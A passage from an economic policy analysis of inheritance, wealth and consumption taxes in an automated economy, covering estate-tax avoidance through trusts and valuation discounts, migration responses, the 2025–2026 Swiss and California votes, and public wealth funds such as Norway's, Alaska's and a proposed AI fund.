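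The two theories differ mainly in where inequality comes from. In Farhi and Werning's model, parents are unequal only because some earn more than others, and the government can deal with that by taxing income from work. In Piketty and Saez's model, parents also differ in what they inherited, which a tax on work can't correct. An automated economy would be much closer to Piketty and Saez's assumption, because hardly any inequality would come from pay. Farhi and Werning's argument for helping poor parents leave something to their children would still apply, though, and it doesn't conflict with a high tax on large fortunes. In a later paper, Farhi and Werning (2013) assumed instead that parents differ in how much they care about their children, and found that the best policy could be anything from a tax to a subsidy, depending on how much the government wanted to redistribute.

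### Heirs who work less

Piketty and Saez's formula ignores one benefit of the tax, that people work more when they inherit less. Brülhart and colleagues measured this effect with tax records for the Swiss canton of Bern. They followed the earnings of people who received 135,150 inheritances between 2002 and 2019 and compared them with the earnings of people who had 5,340 lottery wins. The average inheritance and the average win were each about three years' pay.

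People of all ages earned less after inheriting, and the drop was largest among those who inherited between the ages of 55 and 64, mostly because they retired early. Lottery winners earned about 15 cents less over the rest of their careers for every dollar they won. For heirs, the figure is between 4 and 31 cents. The range is wide because people who expect an inheritance may cut back on work years before they receive it, and researchers can't tell from tax records why they cut back.

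Brülhart and colleagues estimate that people would do 0.8% more work if all inheritances disappeared, or between 0.5% and 1.9% depending on how parents responded. The 0.8% increase would be worth about 0.5% of output if labor's share of output were 65%, and 0.04% if it were 5%.

How the government uses the revenue matters more than this direct effect. In their model, a 30% tax that funds a wage subsidy raises total earnings by about 0.5% and reduces the share of people who retire early by about two percentage points. If the government instead pays the money out in equal sums, people work less overall, but their welfare improves by more. Equal payments would therefore be the obvious choice in an economy that hardly needs workers.

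### When growth depends on saving

If the government pays out the revenue in equal sums, Piketty and Saez's formula simplifies to (1 − left / (R/G)) / (1 + e). In the automated case with ordinary returns, someone who saves from average pay for 40 years accumulates 2.4% of average wealth, so people who inherit nothing would leave almost nothing. If the elasticity e is 0.2, the best tax rate for them is about 82%, close to the rate that maximizes revenue.

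The weak point in this calculation is e. Trammell and Patel argue that taxing capital would do much more harm after full automation than today. Growth now comes mainly from technology that makes workers more productive, so if people save less, income ends up lower but eventually grows as fast as before. When capital can produce more capital without workers, growth depends on how much owners reinvest, so lower saving slows it permanently.

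Suppose a thirtieth of all wealth is passed on each year and the government taxes it at 40%, with no exemption. The government divides the revenue equally among households, which spend it all. Owners keep saving as before.

| Case | Yearly payment per household | Growth without the tax | Growth with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated case with ordinary returns | $25,300 | 3% | 1.7% |
| Automated case with high returns | $4,200 | 20% | 18.7% |

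The payments are for a year in which average household income is $100,000 and average pay is $5,000. In both cases the economy is a third smaller after 30 years than it would have been without the tax, and 55% smaller after 60 years. Because the loss keeps growing, no single value of e describes it, so the formula doesn't apply.

A household that lives on pay would still have a higher yearly income with the tax than without it for about 135 years if returns are ordinary, and for about 46 years if they are high. People born much later would lose, as would anyone who owns a good deal of capital. If owners respond by saving less, the loss comes sooner. If the government invests the revenue instead of handing it out to be spent, growth need not slow at all.

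### Wages while people still work

Albrecht expects a tax on capital to hurt workers as long as work still matters. If the tax pushes savers' return below what they require, capital shrinks until the return before tax has risen enough to make up for the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn less.

Under the elasticity-2 formula from the discussion of labor's share, savers who require a 3% return build up about 5.4 times as much capital as today, and the average household earns $98,000 from work. With a 25% tax on capital income, savers need a 4% return before tax, so they build up only about twice today's capital, and the household earns about $78,000 from work. The tax raises less than $12,000 per household, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

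This is worse when firms can easily swap machines for workers and back, because they then cut back sharply on machines when machines cost more. Albrecht therefore sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's position, since capital has to respond strongly to returns for labor's share to collapse, but weakly for a tax on capital to help workers. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it wouldn't stop them from spending it.

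This is a serious objection to taxing the return on capital every year, but it is much weaker against a tax on inheritances. Savers in Albrecht's model refuse to accept even slightly less than 3%, while people who leave money by accident would have saved it anyway. If a 40% inheritance tax reduced all capital by 10%, the most that the measured elasticities imply, pay in the same example would fall by about $2,500 per household. The tax would raise about $21,000 if 1.8% of wealth changed hands each year. The measured elasticities may understate the long-run response, but they would have to be several times too low to reverse this result.

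### The rate that holds a fortune level

A government might instead want a rate that keeps rich families from pulling further ahead. That rate follows from how much faster their wealth grows. If a fortune grows *d* faster than the economy and passes to one heir every *H* years, the tax that returns it to its starting size is:

1 − e^(−*dH*)

| Advantage over the economy's growth | Years between taxes | Rate at death | Yearly wealth tax with the same effect |
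|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 30 | 45% | 2% |
| 3 points | 30 | 59% | 3% |
| 5 points | 30 | 78% | 5% |
| 2 points | 60 | 70% | 2% |
| 5 points | 60 | 95% | 5% |

Dividing a fortune among heirs lowers the necessary rate. If there are two children and both marry people without wealth, offsetting an advantage of 5 points takes a rate of 55% instead of 78%. Longer lives raise the necessary rate, because the fortune has more time to grow before it is taxed, a problem that a yearly tax avoids.

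A 40% tax every 30 years takes as much from a fortune as a yearly tax of about 1.7%. The share of the return that this takes varies widely among the cases.

| Case | Return | Share of the return that a 40% tax takes | What an heir can spend and still keep pace, without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 5% | 34% | 3% of wealth a year | 1.3% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 5% | 34% | 2% | 0.3% |
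| Automated case with high returns | 30% | 6% | 10% | 8.3% |

With ordinary returns, an heir to $10 million who wanted to preserve the family's position could spend only $30,000 a year, so most such fortunes would decline. With high returns, the heir could spend $830,000 a year. A tax rate that seems severe today would barely slow the growth of a fortune that earned 30% a year.

### Taxing wealth or spending instead

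Trammell and Patel would tax capital heavily, especially large inheritances, while subsidizing small ones. They argue that people care less about what their heirs will receive than about their own future spending, and that about half of all bequests are accidental. Taxing a bequest should therefore discourage saving less than taxing the same person's wealth every year. They don't base their case on whether heirs deserve their money, because hardly anyone's income would reflect merit in a fully automated economy.

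That reasoning is sound for most people, but it is less convincing for the families it matters most to tax. Trammell and Patel expect most of the wealth to end up with families who save deliberately for their descendants, so their bequests would rarely be accidental. Some very rich people seem to value wealth for its own sake, and taxing their estates would reduce their saving only a little, but nobody knows how many of the very rich are like this.

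An annual tax on wealth has the advantage of reaching people who live a long time or get rich after they inherit. If two people each inherit $1 million, thirty years later one may have $500,000 and the other $50 million, but both will have owed the same inheritance tax. For this reason, Piketty and Saez (2012) conclude in *A Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation* that when returns are unpredictable and people can't insure against bad ones, the best policy shifts from taxing inheritances once toward taxing capital over a lifetime. But people can avoid a yearly tax only by saving less, which makes Albrecht's objection and the effect on growth more serious.

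A flat tax on spending gives people no reason to save less, because it applies equally to spending now and spending later. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that it has the same effect as a tax on pay combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A permanent 100% tax on purchases halves what any fortune can buy, just as a one-time 50% tax on wealth would, but the owner pays only when spending. If there is no income from work and the government returns the revenue in equal payments, a high enough rate brings everyone's spending close to equal without reducing investment.

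But a tax on spending doesn't change who owns companies. An heir who lives modestly and reinvests everything else pays almost no tax and keeps the votes and influence that come with shares. Trammell and Patel consider this the main reason to redistribute capital itself. A progressive version, with higher rates for people who spend more, would also tempt the rich to put off spending until a government cuts the rates.

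Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law already requires of foundations. This amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a limit. To keep large fortunes from outgrowing the economy, the required share would have to equal the gap between the rate of return, *r*, and the growth rate, *g*, or 10% a year in the automated case with high returns. The rule would limit inequality, but it would do so by turning investment into consumption, and owners would have an incentive to label investments as spending.

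### Which taxes should come first

Korinek and Lockwood propose an order for these reforms that depends on how far automation has gone. The taxes that governments rely on now would fail first. In their model, the most that a tax on pay can raise, as a share of output, is:

labor share / (1 + ε × labor share)

ε measures how strongly the amount people work responds to how much of their pay they keep after tax. If ε is 0.3, taxes on labor can raise at most 58% of output at today's labor share of 70%, and under 5% when the labor share is 5%. All American taxes together raise about 25% of output.

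Governments would therefore move from taxing work to taxing consumption. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current American revenue this way would take a tax of about 37.5% on purchases. In the automated cases, owners reinvest so much that people consume only 43% or 37% of national income, and the tax would have to be 58% or 68% respectively. At such rates evasion becomes very profitable, and people do more for themselves at home to avoid the tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax ordinary returns on capital only when these problems prevent a consumption tax from going high enough. For the same reason, they would tax AI services that households buy, but not the chips and robots that firms use to produce other things.

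They would also tax rents at every stage. Rents are income above what it takes to get someone to invest, such as income from land, radio spectrum or a monopoly. Taxing them doesn't reduce what the economy produces, because the land is there whether or not the owner pays. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded, and a tax office that mistook the reward for a rent would discourage the next investment.

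The households in Korinek and Lockwood's model live forever, so the model has no bequests and can't show where an inheritance tax belongs in the sequence. The tax could reasonably come early. A tax on accidental bequests is much like a tax on rents, because nobody saved the money in order to leave it. It would also reach fortunes that a consumption tax would largely miss because their owners spend so little.

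In the last stage, AI systems control most capital and reinvest it for their own purposes, so people consume little of what these systems produce. Taxing people's purchases would then raise very little, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to take later. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%, however fast the capital grows. If people are less willing to trade present for future consumption, fast growth justifies taking more now, and with a net return of 20% the best rate rises to about 11%.

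A yearly wealth tax of 4% takes as much over 30 years as a 70% tax on an estate. But an AI system does not die, so a government that relied on inheritance taxes would never collect anything from it.

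## Avoiding the tax through trusts, valuation and moving abroad

The richest Americans pay only about half the estate tax rate that the law sets, according to *Taxing Billionaires* (Moretti and Wilson, 2023). Two reasons are charitable bequests and legal tax planning. Owners can report a low value for what they pass on, give it away before it grows, or put it in a trust that lasts for centuries. They can also move to a place without the tax.

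### Low values for private shares

Anyone can look up the price of a listed share, but an appraiser has to estimate the value of a private one. Appraisers discount a minority stake because its buyer would have no control over the company and might struggle to resell it. This discount can be reasonable, as South Korea found no bidders for its stake in Nexon's holding company.

But families can create such a discount on purpose. Suppose a mother puts $100 million of listed shares into a family partnership and gives each of her four children a quarter of it. An appraiser might value each child's stake at 35% less than the $25 million of shares behind it, because no child controls the partnership. She reports gifts of $65 million instead of $100 million, which saves $14 million in tax at a 40% rate. The children can later wind up the partnership together and take out the full $100 million. The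 Congressional Research Service's *Trusts* (2026) cites discounts of 30% to 50%.

The Biden administration's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (U.S. Treasury, 2024) proposed a new valuation rule for private assets of which a family together owns at least 25%. The IRS would value each relative's part as a proportional share of the family's whole holding. This would stop families from using partnerships to lower the taxable value of their assets. It would be hard on an heir who has a minority stake and no real control, for instance after a quarrel with the siblings who run the company.

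A 35% discount also lets the $15 million exclusion cover shares worth $23 million, so a gift made before the shares grow shelters about 50% more than it would without the discount.

### Passing on only the growth

An owner who has used up the exclusion can still pass on growth through a grantor retained annuity trust, sometimes called a Walton trust after the family that owns Walmart. The owner puts in shares, takes back fixed yearly payments, and leaves whatever remains to the children. Gift tax applies only to the expected remainder. The IRS calculates this remainder by assuming the shares will earn an official interest rate, which it updates monthly based on government bond yields.

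Suppose the owner puts $100 million into a trust for two years when the official rate is 5%. Two yearly payments of $53.8 million back to the owner are worth $100 million today at that rate, so on paper the children get nothing and the owner owes no gift tax.

If the shares return 7% a year, they grow to $107 million in the first year. The first payment leaves $53.2 million, which grows to $56.9 million, and the second payment leaves $3.2 million for the children. With a return of 40%, the children get $66.9 million. If the shares earn less than 5%, the trust runs out of money, the owner gets everything back and can try again, and nobody owes any tax.

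| Yearly return on the shares | Passes untaxed if the official rate is 5% | Passes untaxed if the official rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | nothing | nothing |
| 7% | $3.2 million | nothing |
| 30% | $45.3 million | nothing |
| 40% | $66.9 million | $19.7 million |

Fast growth weakens any tax that depends only on an asset's value at the date of transfer, because most of what the children receive is growth after that date. Suppose an owner puts $100 million of shares into a two-year trust. Without the trust, a 40% estate tax would apply to the shares and all their growth. The trust saves the family about 3% of that tax if the shares return 7% a year, and 34% if they return 40%. If the owner spends ten years setting up a new trust each time the last one ends, 13% of the fortune leaves the estate at 7% returns, and 88% at 40% returns.

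The right-hand column is a check on this argument. If capital in general returned 30%, government bonds would probably pay far more than they do now, and the official rate would rise with them. A trust holding an average investment would then pass nothing on to heirs. But owners can choose which shares to put in the trust, and shares in the fastest-growing companies would still beat the official rate.

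They can also put each company's shares in a separate trust. Suppose half of the $100 million is in a company that gains 40% a year and half is in one that loses 30% a year. With an official rate of 5%, a single trust that makes its payments from both holdings in proportion to their value leaves the children $6 million. Two separate trusts leave them $33 million, because the losses in one don't reduce what the other passes on.

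A related method is to sell the shares to a trust for a promissory note. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an owner sells a trust $100 million of assets for a note that pays 2% interest. If the assets grow 10% a year, the trust is left with $8 million after one year and $27 million after three. Both methods rely on a mismatch in American law, which treats the owner and this kind of trust as the same person for income tax but as separate for estate tax. A sale between them therefore creates no taxable gain, yet it removes the assets from the estate.

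The same mismatch lets the owner pay the trust's income tax without making a taxable gift. A $100 million trust that earns 7% a year, all of it taxed annually at 23.8%, grows to $475 million in 30 years if it pays its own tax and to $761 million if the owner pays. Shortly before death, the owner can also swap cash for the trust's most appreciated shares, so that the purchase-price reset eliminates their taxable gain.

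The U.S. Treasury proposed that annuity trusts last at least ten years and that the taxable gift be at least 25% of what the owner puts in. The Senate Finance Committee's *GRATs Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) describes a bill that would have set the minimum term at 15 years. Both proposals would have counted the owner's payments of the trust's income tax as gifts. The aim was to make a failed trust costly. An owner who put in $100 million would pay gift tax on at least $25 million even if the shares collapsed, and if the owner died during the term, most of the assets would return to the estate.

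These rules would discourage the method today but do little to stop it if growth were fast. With a 5% official rate, a ten-year trust that met the Treasury's conditions and earned 30% a year would leave the children about $965 million, for a gift tax of $10 million. A long term would even help the family, because it locks in the official rate. A 2021 House bill took a better approach by counting whatever was in the trust when the owner died as part of the estate, which would tax the growth as well.

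### Trusts that outlast the family's estates

Estate tax applies to what a dead person owned. The beneficiary of a trust usually has no right to take out the property, so it isn't taxed when the beneficiary dies. For centuries the English common-law rule against perpetuities limited this by requiring a trust to end within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it began. Many American states have now repealed the rule or allow trusts to last 350 or 1,000 years.

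Congress tried to protect the estate tax with a separate 40% tax on transfers that skip a generation, such as gifts to grandchildren. That tax has its own $15 million exemption, and if an owner applies the exemption to a trust, it also covers all the trust's later growth. If a fortune grew as fast as the economy before tax, a 40% tax at each of three deaths would reduce it to 22% of its original size relative to the economy. In an exempt trust, the same fortune would not shrink.

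Fifteen million dollars is little to a billionaire, but a trust holding that much can buy more assets with borrowed money. Lawyers commonly suggest that a trust's own money should make up about a tenth of its assets, so a trust with $15 million might buy another $135 million of shares from the owner in exchange for a promissory note at 5% interest. If the shares returned 7% a year, the trust would have about $75 million left after repaying the note ten years later. If they returned 30%, it would have about $1.85 billion. In either case, the exemption would permanently shelter the whole amount.

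The U.S. Treasury describes two smaller ways that trusts avoid tax. Because a loan isn't a taxable distribution, trustees lend money to beneficiaries instead of paying it out, and often never ask for it back. They also name certain tax-exempt organizations as possible recipients, which can prevent the generation-skipping tax from applying even if the organizations never receive any money. The Treasury wanted to treat the loans as distributions and to disregard the organizations when determining whether the tax applies.

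It also wanted the exemption to cover only grandchildren, closer generations, and descendants of later generations who were already alive when the trust began. Other reformers would end the exemption after 50 years, restore the rule against perpetuities in federal law, or charge perpetual trusts 2% a year. In the high-returns case, a 2% charge would take only a fifteenth of the return, so the time limits would have more effect.

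### Loans and charitable trusts

Fay, the widow with $20 million of shares that cost her $1 million, can spend her wealth without selling any shares. To raise $1 million by selling, she would have to sell $1.29 million of shares, because she would owe 23.8% tax on the gain. If she borrows the $1 million against her shares instead, she owes no tax, because a loan isn't income. After she dies, the reset removes the gain, and her heirs can sell shares tax-free to repay the bank.

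The saving shrinks if the loan is expensive. If the bank charges two percentage points more than her shares earn, borrowing stops being cheaper than selling after about 13 years. The legal scholars Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow found that the richest 1% of Americans take out new loans each year worth only about 1% to 2% of their income, counting the rise in value of what they own as income. They have enough dividends and other cash to live on, so most can avoid the tax by never selling. A tax on gains at death would end both forms of avoidance, while a rule that treated loans as sales would end only borrowing, which is less common.

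Families can also pass money to heirs through gifts to charity. In a charitable lead annuity trust, a charity receives yearly payments and the family gets what remains. If the official interest rate used to value the gift is 5%, a $100 million trust that pays a charity $8 million a year for 20 years creates no taxable gift. If the trust earns 7%, the heirs receive $58 million at the end. If it instead makes nearly all its payments in the last year, they receive up to $122 million. The U.S. Treasury has proposed requiring equal payments and a taxable gift of at least 10% of the amount put into the trust.

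Trusts that pay charity first and leave the rest to family probably matter less than the others. In 2012 about 93% of the 114,000 American trusts that divided their assets between charity and family paid the family first instead.

### How much planning costs in revenue

In *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007), the economist Wojciech Kopczuk compared the estates of wealthy Americans who died suddenly with those of people who had been ill. Estates reported on tax returns were 15% to 20% smaller after an illness of months or years, and 5% to 10% smaller after one of days or weeks. Medical bills and lost income could not explain the difference, so he attributed it to planning near death. People who had put off planning for decades could still remove a sizable part of their estates in their last months. Their delay suggests that many of them cared more about keeping control of their wealth than about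 saving tax.

In 2021 the news organization ProPublica analyzed leaked tax records and found that more than half of the 100 richest Americans had used annuity trusts and similar devices. On gift tax returns filed that year, Americans reported about $25 billion of gifts to annuity trusts. The official rate had fallen to 0.5% in late 2020. At that rate, the two-year trust passes on $10 million instead of $3 million if the shares return 7%.

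Nobody knows how much wealth trusts hold, because they report their income and not their assets. One study estimates $13 trillion or more, about a quarter of what the top 1% own. The Congressional Research Service used the trusts' income to estimate between $5.4 trillion and $10.8 trillion, depending on whether their assets return 10% or 5%. The U.S. Treasury proposed requiring all but the smallest trusts to report what they own.

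Estimates of the lost revenue vary even more. The Treasury expected its trust reforms to raise $84 billion over ten years and its valuation reform to raise $12 billion. Congress's estimators expected the trust provisions of the 2021 bill to raise $7.9 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). That bill spared existing trusts, so revenue would have grown slowly. The Treasury's plan would also have taxed new sales between owners and their existing trusts. These estimates were made when the exclusion was due to fall by about half in 2026. Congress raised it instead, so the same reforms would bring in less now.

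### Moving to a place without the tax

Until 2001 the federal government gave estates a credit for state estate taxes, so a billionaire's heirs paid the same total wherever in the United States the billionaire had lived. Congress then phased out the credit, and the total began to depend on the state. Moretti and Wilson used this change to study the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. They found that 35% of the billionaires living in states with an estate tax left, and that older billionaires were more likely to move because of the tax. Most states still gained more from the estate tax than they lost in income tax from the people who left.

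The age pattern fits the model in *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), in which an owner leaves if the present value of all future tax is larger than the cost of moving. For a 40% inheritance tax on a fortune that grows as fast as the economy, that present value as a share of the fortune is 40% × e^(−(*r* − *g*) × years until death).

| Years until death | Present-day case | Automated case with ordinary returns | Automated case with high returns |
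|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 22% | 2% |
| 10 | 30% | 33% | 15% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 36% |

When returns are high, an inheritance tax gives young owners little reason to move abroad, but it gives old owners nearly as much reason as it does today. A yearly wealth tax encourages young owners to leave too. In the present-day case, a 2% wealth tax over 30 years has a present value of about 40% of the fortune.

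Swiss evidence points the other way from Moretti and Wilson's. Swiss cantons set their own inheritance taxes, and since 1990 most have stopped taxing what children inherit. E4S finds that this is the main reason the average tax rate on inheritances and gifts fell from 4.6% in 1990 to 1.5% in 2025. Politicians often argued that rich old people would otherwise move to a canton with lower taxes. Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet tested this in *Alleged Tax Competition* (2014) with 36 years of data on the cantons' reforms, and found that the number of high-income elderly taxpayers hardly responded to the tax rates. Both studies could be right, since the 400 richest Americans are far richer than the typical well-off Swiss pensioner and have more to gain from moving.

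Studies of yearly wealth taxes show a similar range of responses. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) cites a study of Bø, a Norwegian municipality that cut its part of the wealth tax from 0.85% to 0.35% in 2021. People moving in accounted for about 79% of the resulting rise in taxable wealth. But taking a second home in another Norwegian town changes a person's life little. For moves between countries, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites a much smaller response, about 2% fewer top wealth-holders for each percentage point of wealth tax. Even within the United States, only 2.4% of millionaires change state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population, because business and family ties keep millionaires in place.

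Those ties could weaken, because a founder who runs a company in Oslo has to be there much of the time, while an heir who lives on dividends from automated firms can live anywhere. A number of very rich people have also left Norway since 2022, and *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* models such moves as spreading from one rich person to another. If moves do spread this way, averages from calmer periods would understate how many people could leave after a large tax increase.

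### Votes in Switzerland and California

On November 30, 2025, Swiss voters rejected a federal tax of 50% on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. The youth wing of the Social Democrats had proposed it to pay for climate policy. About 78% voted no, and no canton voted in favor. The government had opposed the tax, partly because it expected rich people to leave. The proposal did call for rules to stop people from avoiding the tax by moving away.

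Family firms were the other main concern, since the heir to a company worth a billion francs would have owed 475 million. About 71% of Swiss voters had already rejected a 20% tax on estates above 2 million francs in 2015, so the very high rate can't fully explain the defeat.

California's vote was closer. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth. The health workers' union behind it expected the tax to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare, which implies taxable fortunes of about $2 trillion. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. Governor Gavin Newsom and other leading Democrats opposed it, and opponents outspent supporters about ten to one.

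Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose the income tax they pay. The tax would have applied to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so leaving after that date would not have avoided it. But a billionaire might still leave because a state that has levied a one-time tax can levy another.

Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union has promised to try again in 2028, but it would have to persuade voters to undo the ban because lawmakers can't override it. Taxes on high incomes fared better in 2026. Californians extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million.

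### When the capital moves and the owner stays

Some taxes depend on where the owner lives and others on where the capital is. An estate tax or a wealth tax normally applies to everything a resident owns, including a factory abroad, so the owner can avoid it by moving to another country but not by moving the factory. A country taxes the profits of a factory on its soil whoever owns it, so the owner can avoid that tax by building the next factory abroad, without moving there.

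Trammell and Patel point out that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is, so taxes based on capital's location are easier to escape than taxes based on the owner's residence. They expect automation to make them easier still to escape. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space, outside every country's tax system. Owners could also shift their capital faster by putting new investment in another country and letting the old equipment wear out.

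Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The owner then invests all income in the other country, including the money that would have replaced worn-out machines. The owner will have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax after ln(1.5) / (return + depreciation) years, where the return is net of depreciation.

| Return | Depreciation | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
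|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 8 years |
| 5% | 10% | 2.7 years |
| 30% | none | 16 months |
| 30% | 30% | 8 months |

Faster movement of capital between countries weakens taxes on company profits and robots, but is much less of a threat to inheritance taxes. A country that taxes its residents on everything they own worldwide collects the same amount wherever the robots are, provided its tax office can find and value foreign holdings. This is a good reason to rely more on taxes based on where people live as automation advances. Land can't move, so a country can tax it no matter who owns it or where they live.

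The country would still lose the capital, and with it the tax revenue from local profits. Countries might therefore compete for investment with low taxes even if they could tax their own residents well.

### Exit taxes and agreements between countries

A country can tax people when they leave. The United States goes furthest, taxing the estates of its citizens wherever they live and treating wealthy people who give up citizenship as if they had sold everything they own. A founder with $20 billion in shares that cost almost nothing would owe about $4.8 billion on giving up citizenship, while the estate would owe about $8 billion if the founder remained a citizen until death. American heirs also owe 40% on what they later receive from someone who has left, so leaving saves tax only if the heirs live abroad too.

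Norway used to cancel its exit tax for emigrants who kept their shares for five years. It now makes them pay within twelve years of leaving.

Exit taxes on gains, like gift taxes, miss growth that comes after they are charged, a weakness when growth is fast. A founder who leaves when a company is worth $100 million pays tax on $100 million, even if the company is worth $20 billion ten years later. A country can partly make up for this by continuing to charge inheritance tax for some time after the move. Britain does so for up to ten years, and Germany for five years if the emigrant is a German citizen. A tax that also depends on where the heir lives is harder to escape. Germany and Ireland generally tax an inheritance if either the giver or the recipient lives there, so a parent who moves abroad saves nothing unless the children move too.

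All this depends on tax offices knowing what people own abroad. More than 100 jurisdictions now automatically share information about foreigners' financial accounts. The British MP Liam Byrne, in the New Economics Foundation's *The case for G20 coordination on wealth taxes* (2026), cites an estimate that such measures have cut offshore evasion by wealthy people to about a third of its earlier level in ten years. The exchange covers bank and investment accounts but not houses, and the United States, which has its own system, hasn't joined. The exchange also doesn't help tax offices value private companies, where the largest fortunes are likely to be.

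Byrne wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to promote a common minimum tax on the very rich. Brazil commissioned a design for such a tax from the economist Gabriel Zucman when it held the presidency in 2024. Under his proposal, billionaires would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, with income tax counting towards that minimum. G20 leaders agreed that year to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, but did not commit to a rate.

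Byrne blames the failure of earlier European wealth taxes on low thresholds, which hit owners of ordinary houses, and on exemptions for family firms and discounts for unlisted shares, which the richest used to avoid the tax. The same diagnosis fits the German inheritance tax. A high threshold without exemptions would address both problems, but enough countries would still need to join an agreement to leave the rich with few places to move.

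Trammell and Patel expect such agreements to become both more important and harder to reach. A tax haven's economy is small today because its population is small, so other countries can punish it without much harm to themselves. If capital could produce without workers, the country that attracted the most of it might outgrow all the others combined, and they could no longer sanction it without serious harm to their own economies. They have what they call a tenuous hope that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor each other and to commit to penalties in advance.

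## Public funds that own capital for everyone

A state can own capital itself instead of taxing owners every year. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments, such as shares, bonds and buildings, that a state owns on behalf of the public. According to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026), Texas set up the first one in the nineteenth century to pay for schools with money from public land sales. Since then, most of the money in such funds has come from windfalls such as oil.

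A basic income is a regular payment of the same amount to everyone. A government can finance one from taxes without owning anything, but legislators then have to find the money again in every budget. A fund pays out of the returns on its own capital, and its managers can vote at shareholders' meetings.

Investing through a fund also differs from state ownership of firms. When a state owns a railway or a steelworks, ministers usually answer for how it runs. Most wealth funds buy small stakes in many companies to earn a return and let the managers run them. The difference shrinks as the stakes grow, which matters for some of the AI proposals.

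### Norway and Alaska

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest the state's oil and gas revenue. Zuckerman puts its size at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. It owns shares in thousands of companies, including more than 2% of all European shares. The finance ministry sets the rules, and the central bank chooses the investments and votes the shares. The fund invests only outside Norway. It may not own more than 10% of a listed company, so it can't run the companies it invests in.

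Norway's government may spend the fund's expected return, which it estimates at 3% a year after inflation, through the ordinary budget instead of sending citizens checks. On $390,000 per person, that is about $11,700 a year. The 3% is a guideline, which the government exceeded during the pandemic.

Alaska sends its residents checks from a permanent fund. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into the fund. A state corporation invests the money, and the governor appoints its trustees. Legislators can spend the earnings but not the principal. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the US Senate, puts the fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident.

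Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year, children included, receives the same annual dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund. It was $3,284 in 2022, when legislators added a one-time payment for energy costs, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value over earlier years each year, and legislators divide the money between the dividend and public services. The draw comes to roughly $5,000 per resident, so a $1,000 dividend is about a fifth of it.

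The best evidence on whether the dividend makes people work less comes from the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), they compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividends began in 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job didn't change, and the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think people spent the dividend locally, which created jobs in shops and services and offset any wish to work less.

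This doesn't show how people would respond to a payment they could live on. Brülhart and colleagues found that lottery winners in the Swiss canton of Bern earned about 15 cents less for every dollar they won. At that rate, a $1,000 dividend would lower a person's yearly earnings by $150, too little to show up in a state's employment figures. The offsetting effect also depends on shops needing staff. How people respond hardly matters in either automated case, because work produces so little of the country's income.

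### A bill for half of the AI companies

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would use a tax to give the public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robots. Companies that also do other business would have to split, so that the public would own half of only the AI part.

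Each company would pay in new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. The new shares would come in the same classes as the old ones, so a founder who controls a company through shares with extra votes would also have their share of the votes halved.

A commission of seven people would cast the public's votes. The president would nominate them from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would elect as many directors as its shares allow. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. The commission would hold only half of the votes, but the rest would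 usually belong to many different owners, so it would win most contested votes if even a few of them sided with it.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that this would allow a payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The estimate is right if all the money goes to payments, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 342 million Americans.

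The fund would have difficulty finding $350 billion in cash. Under the bill, payouts may not force it to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Because private owners would hold the other half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than this year's entire AI investment in the United States, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at close to $600 billion. A payout this large would reduce the growth that is supposed to make the fund valuable.

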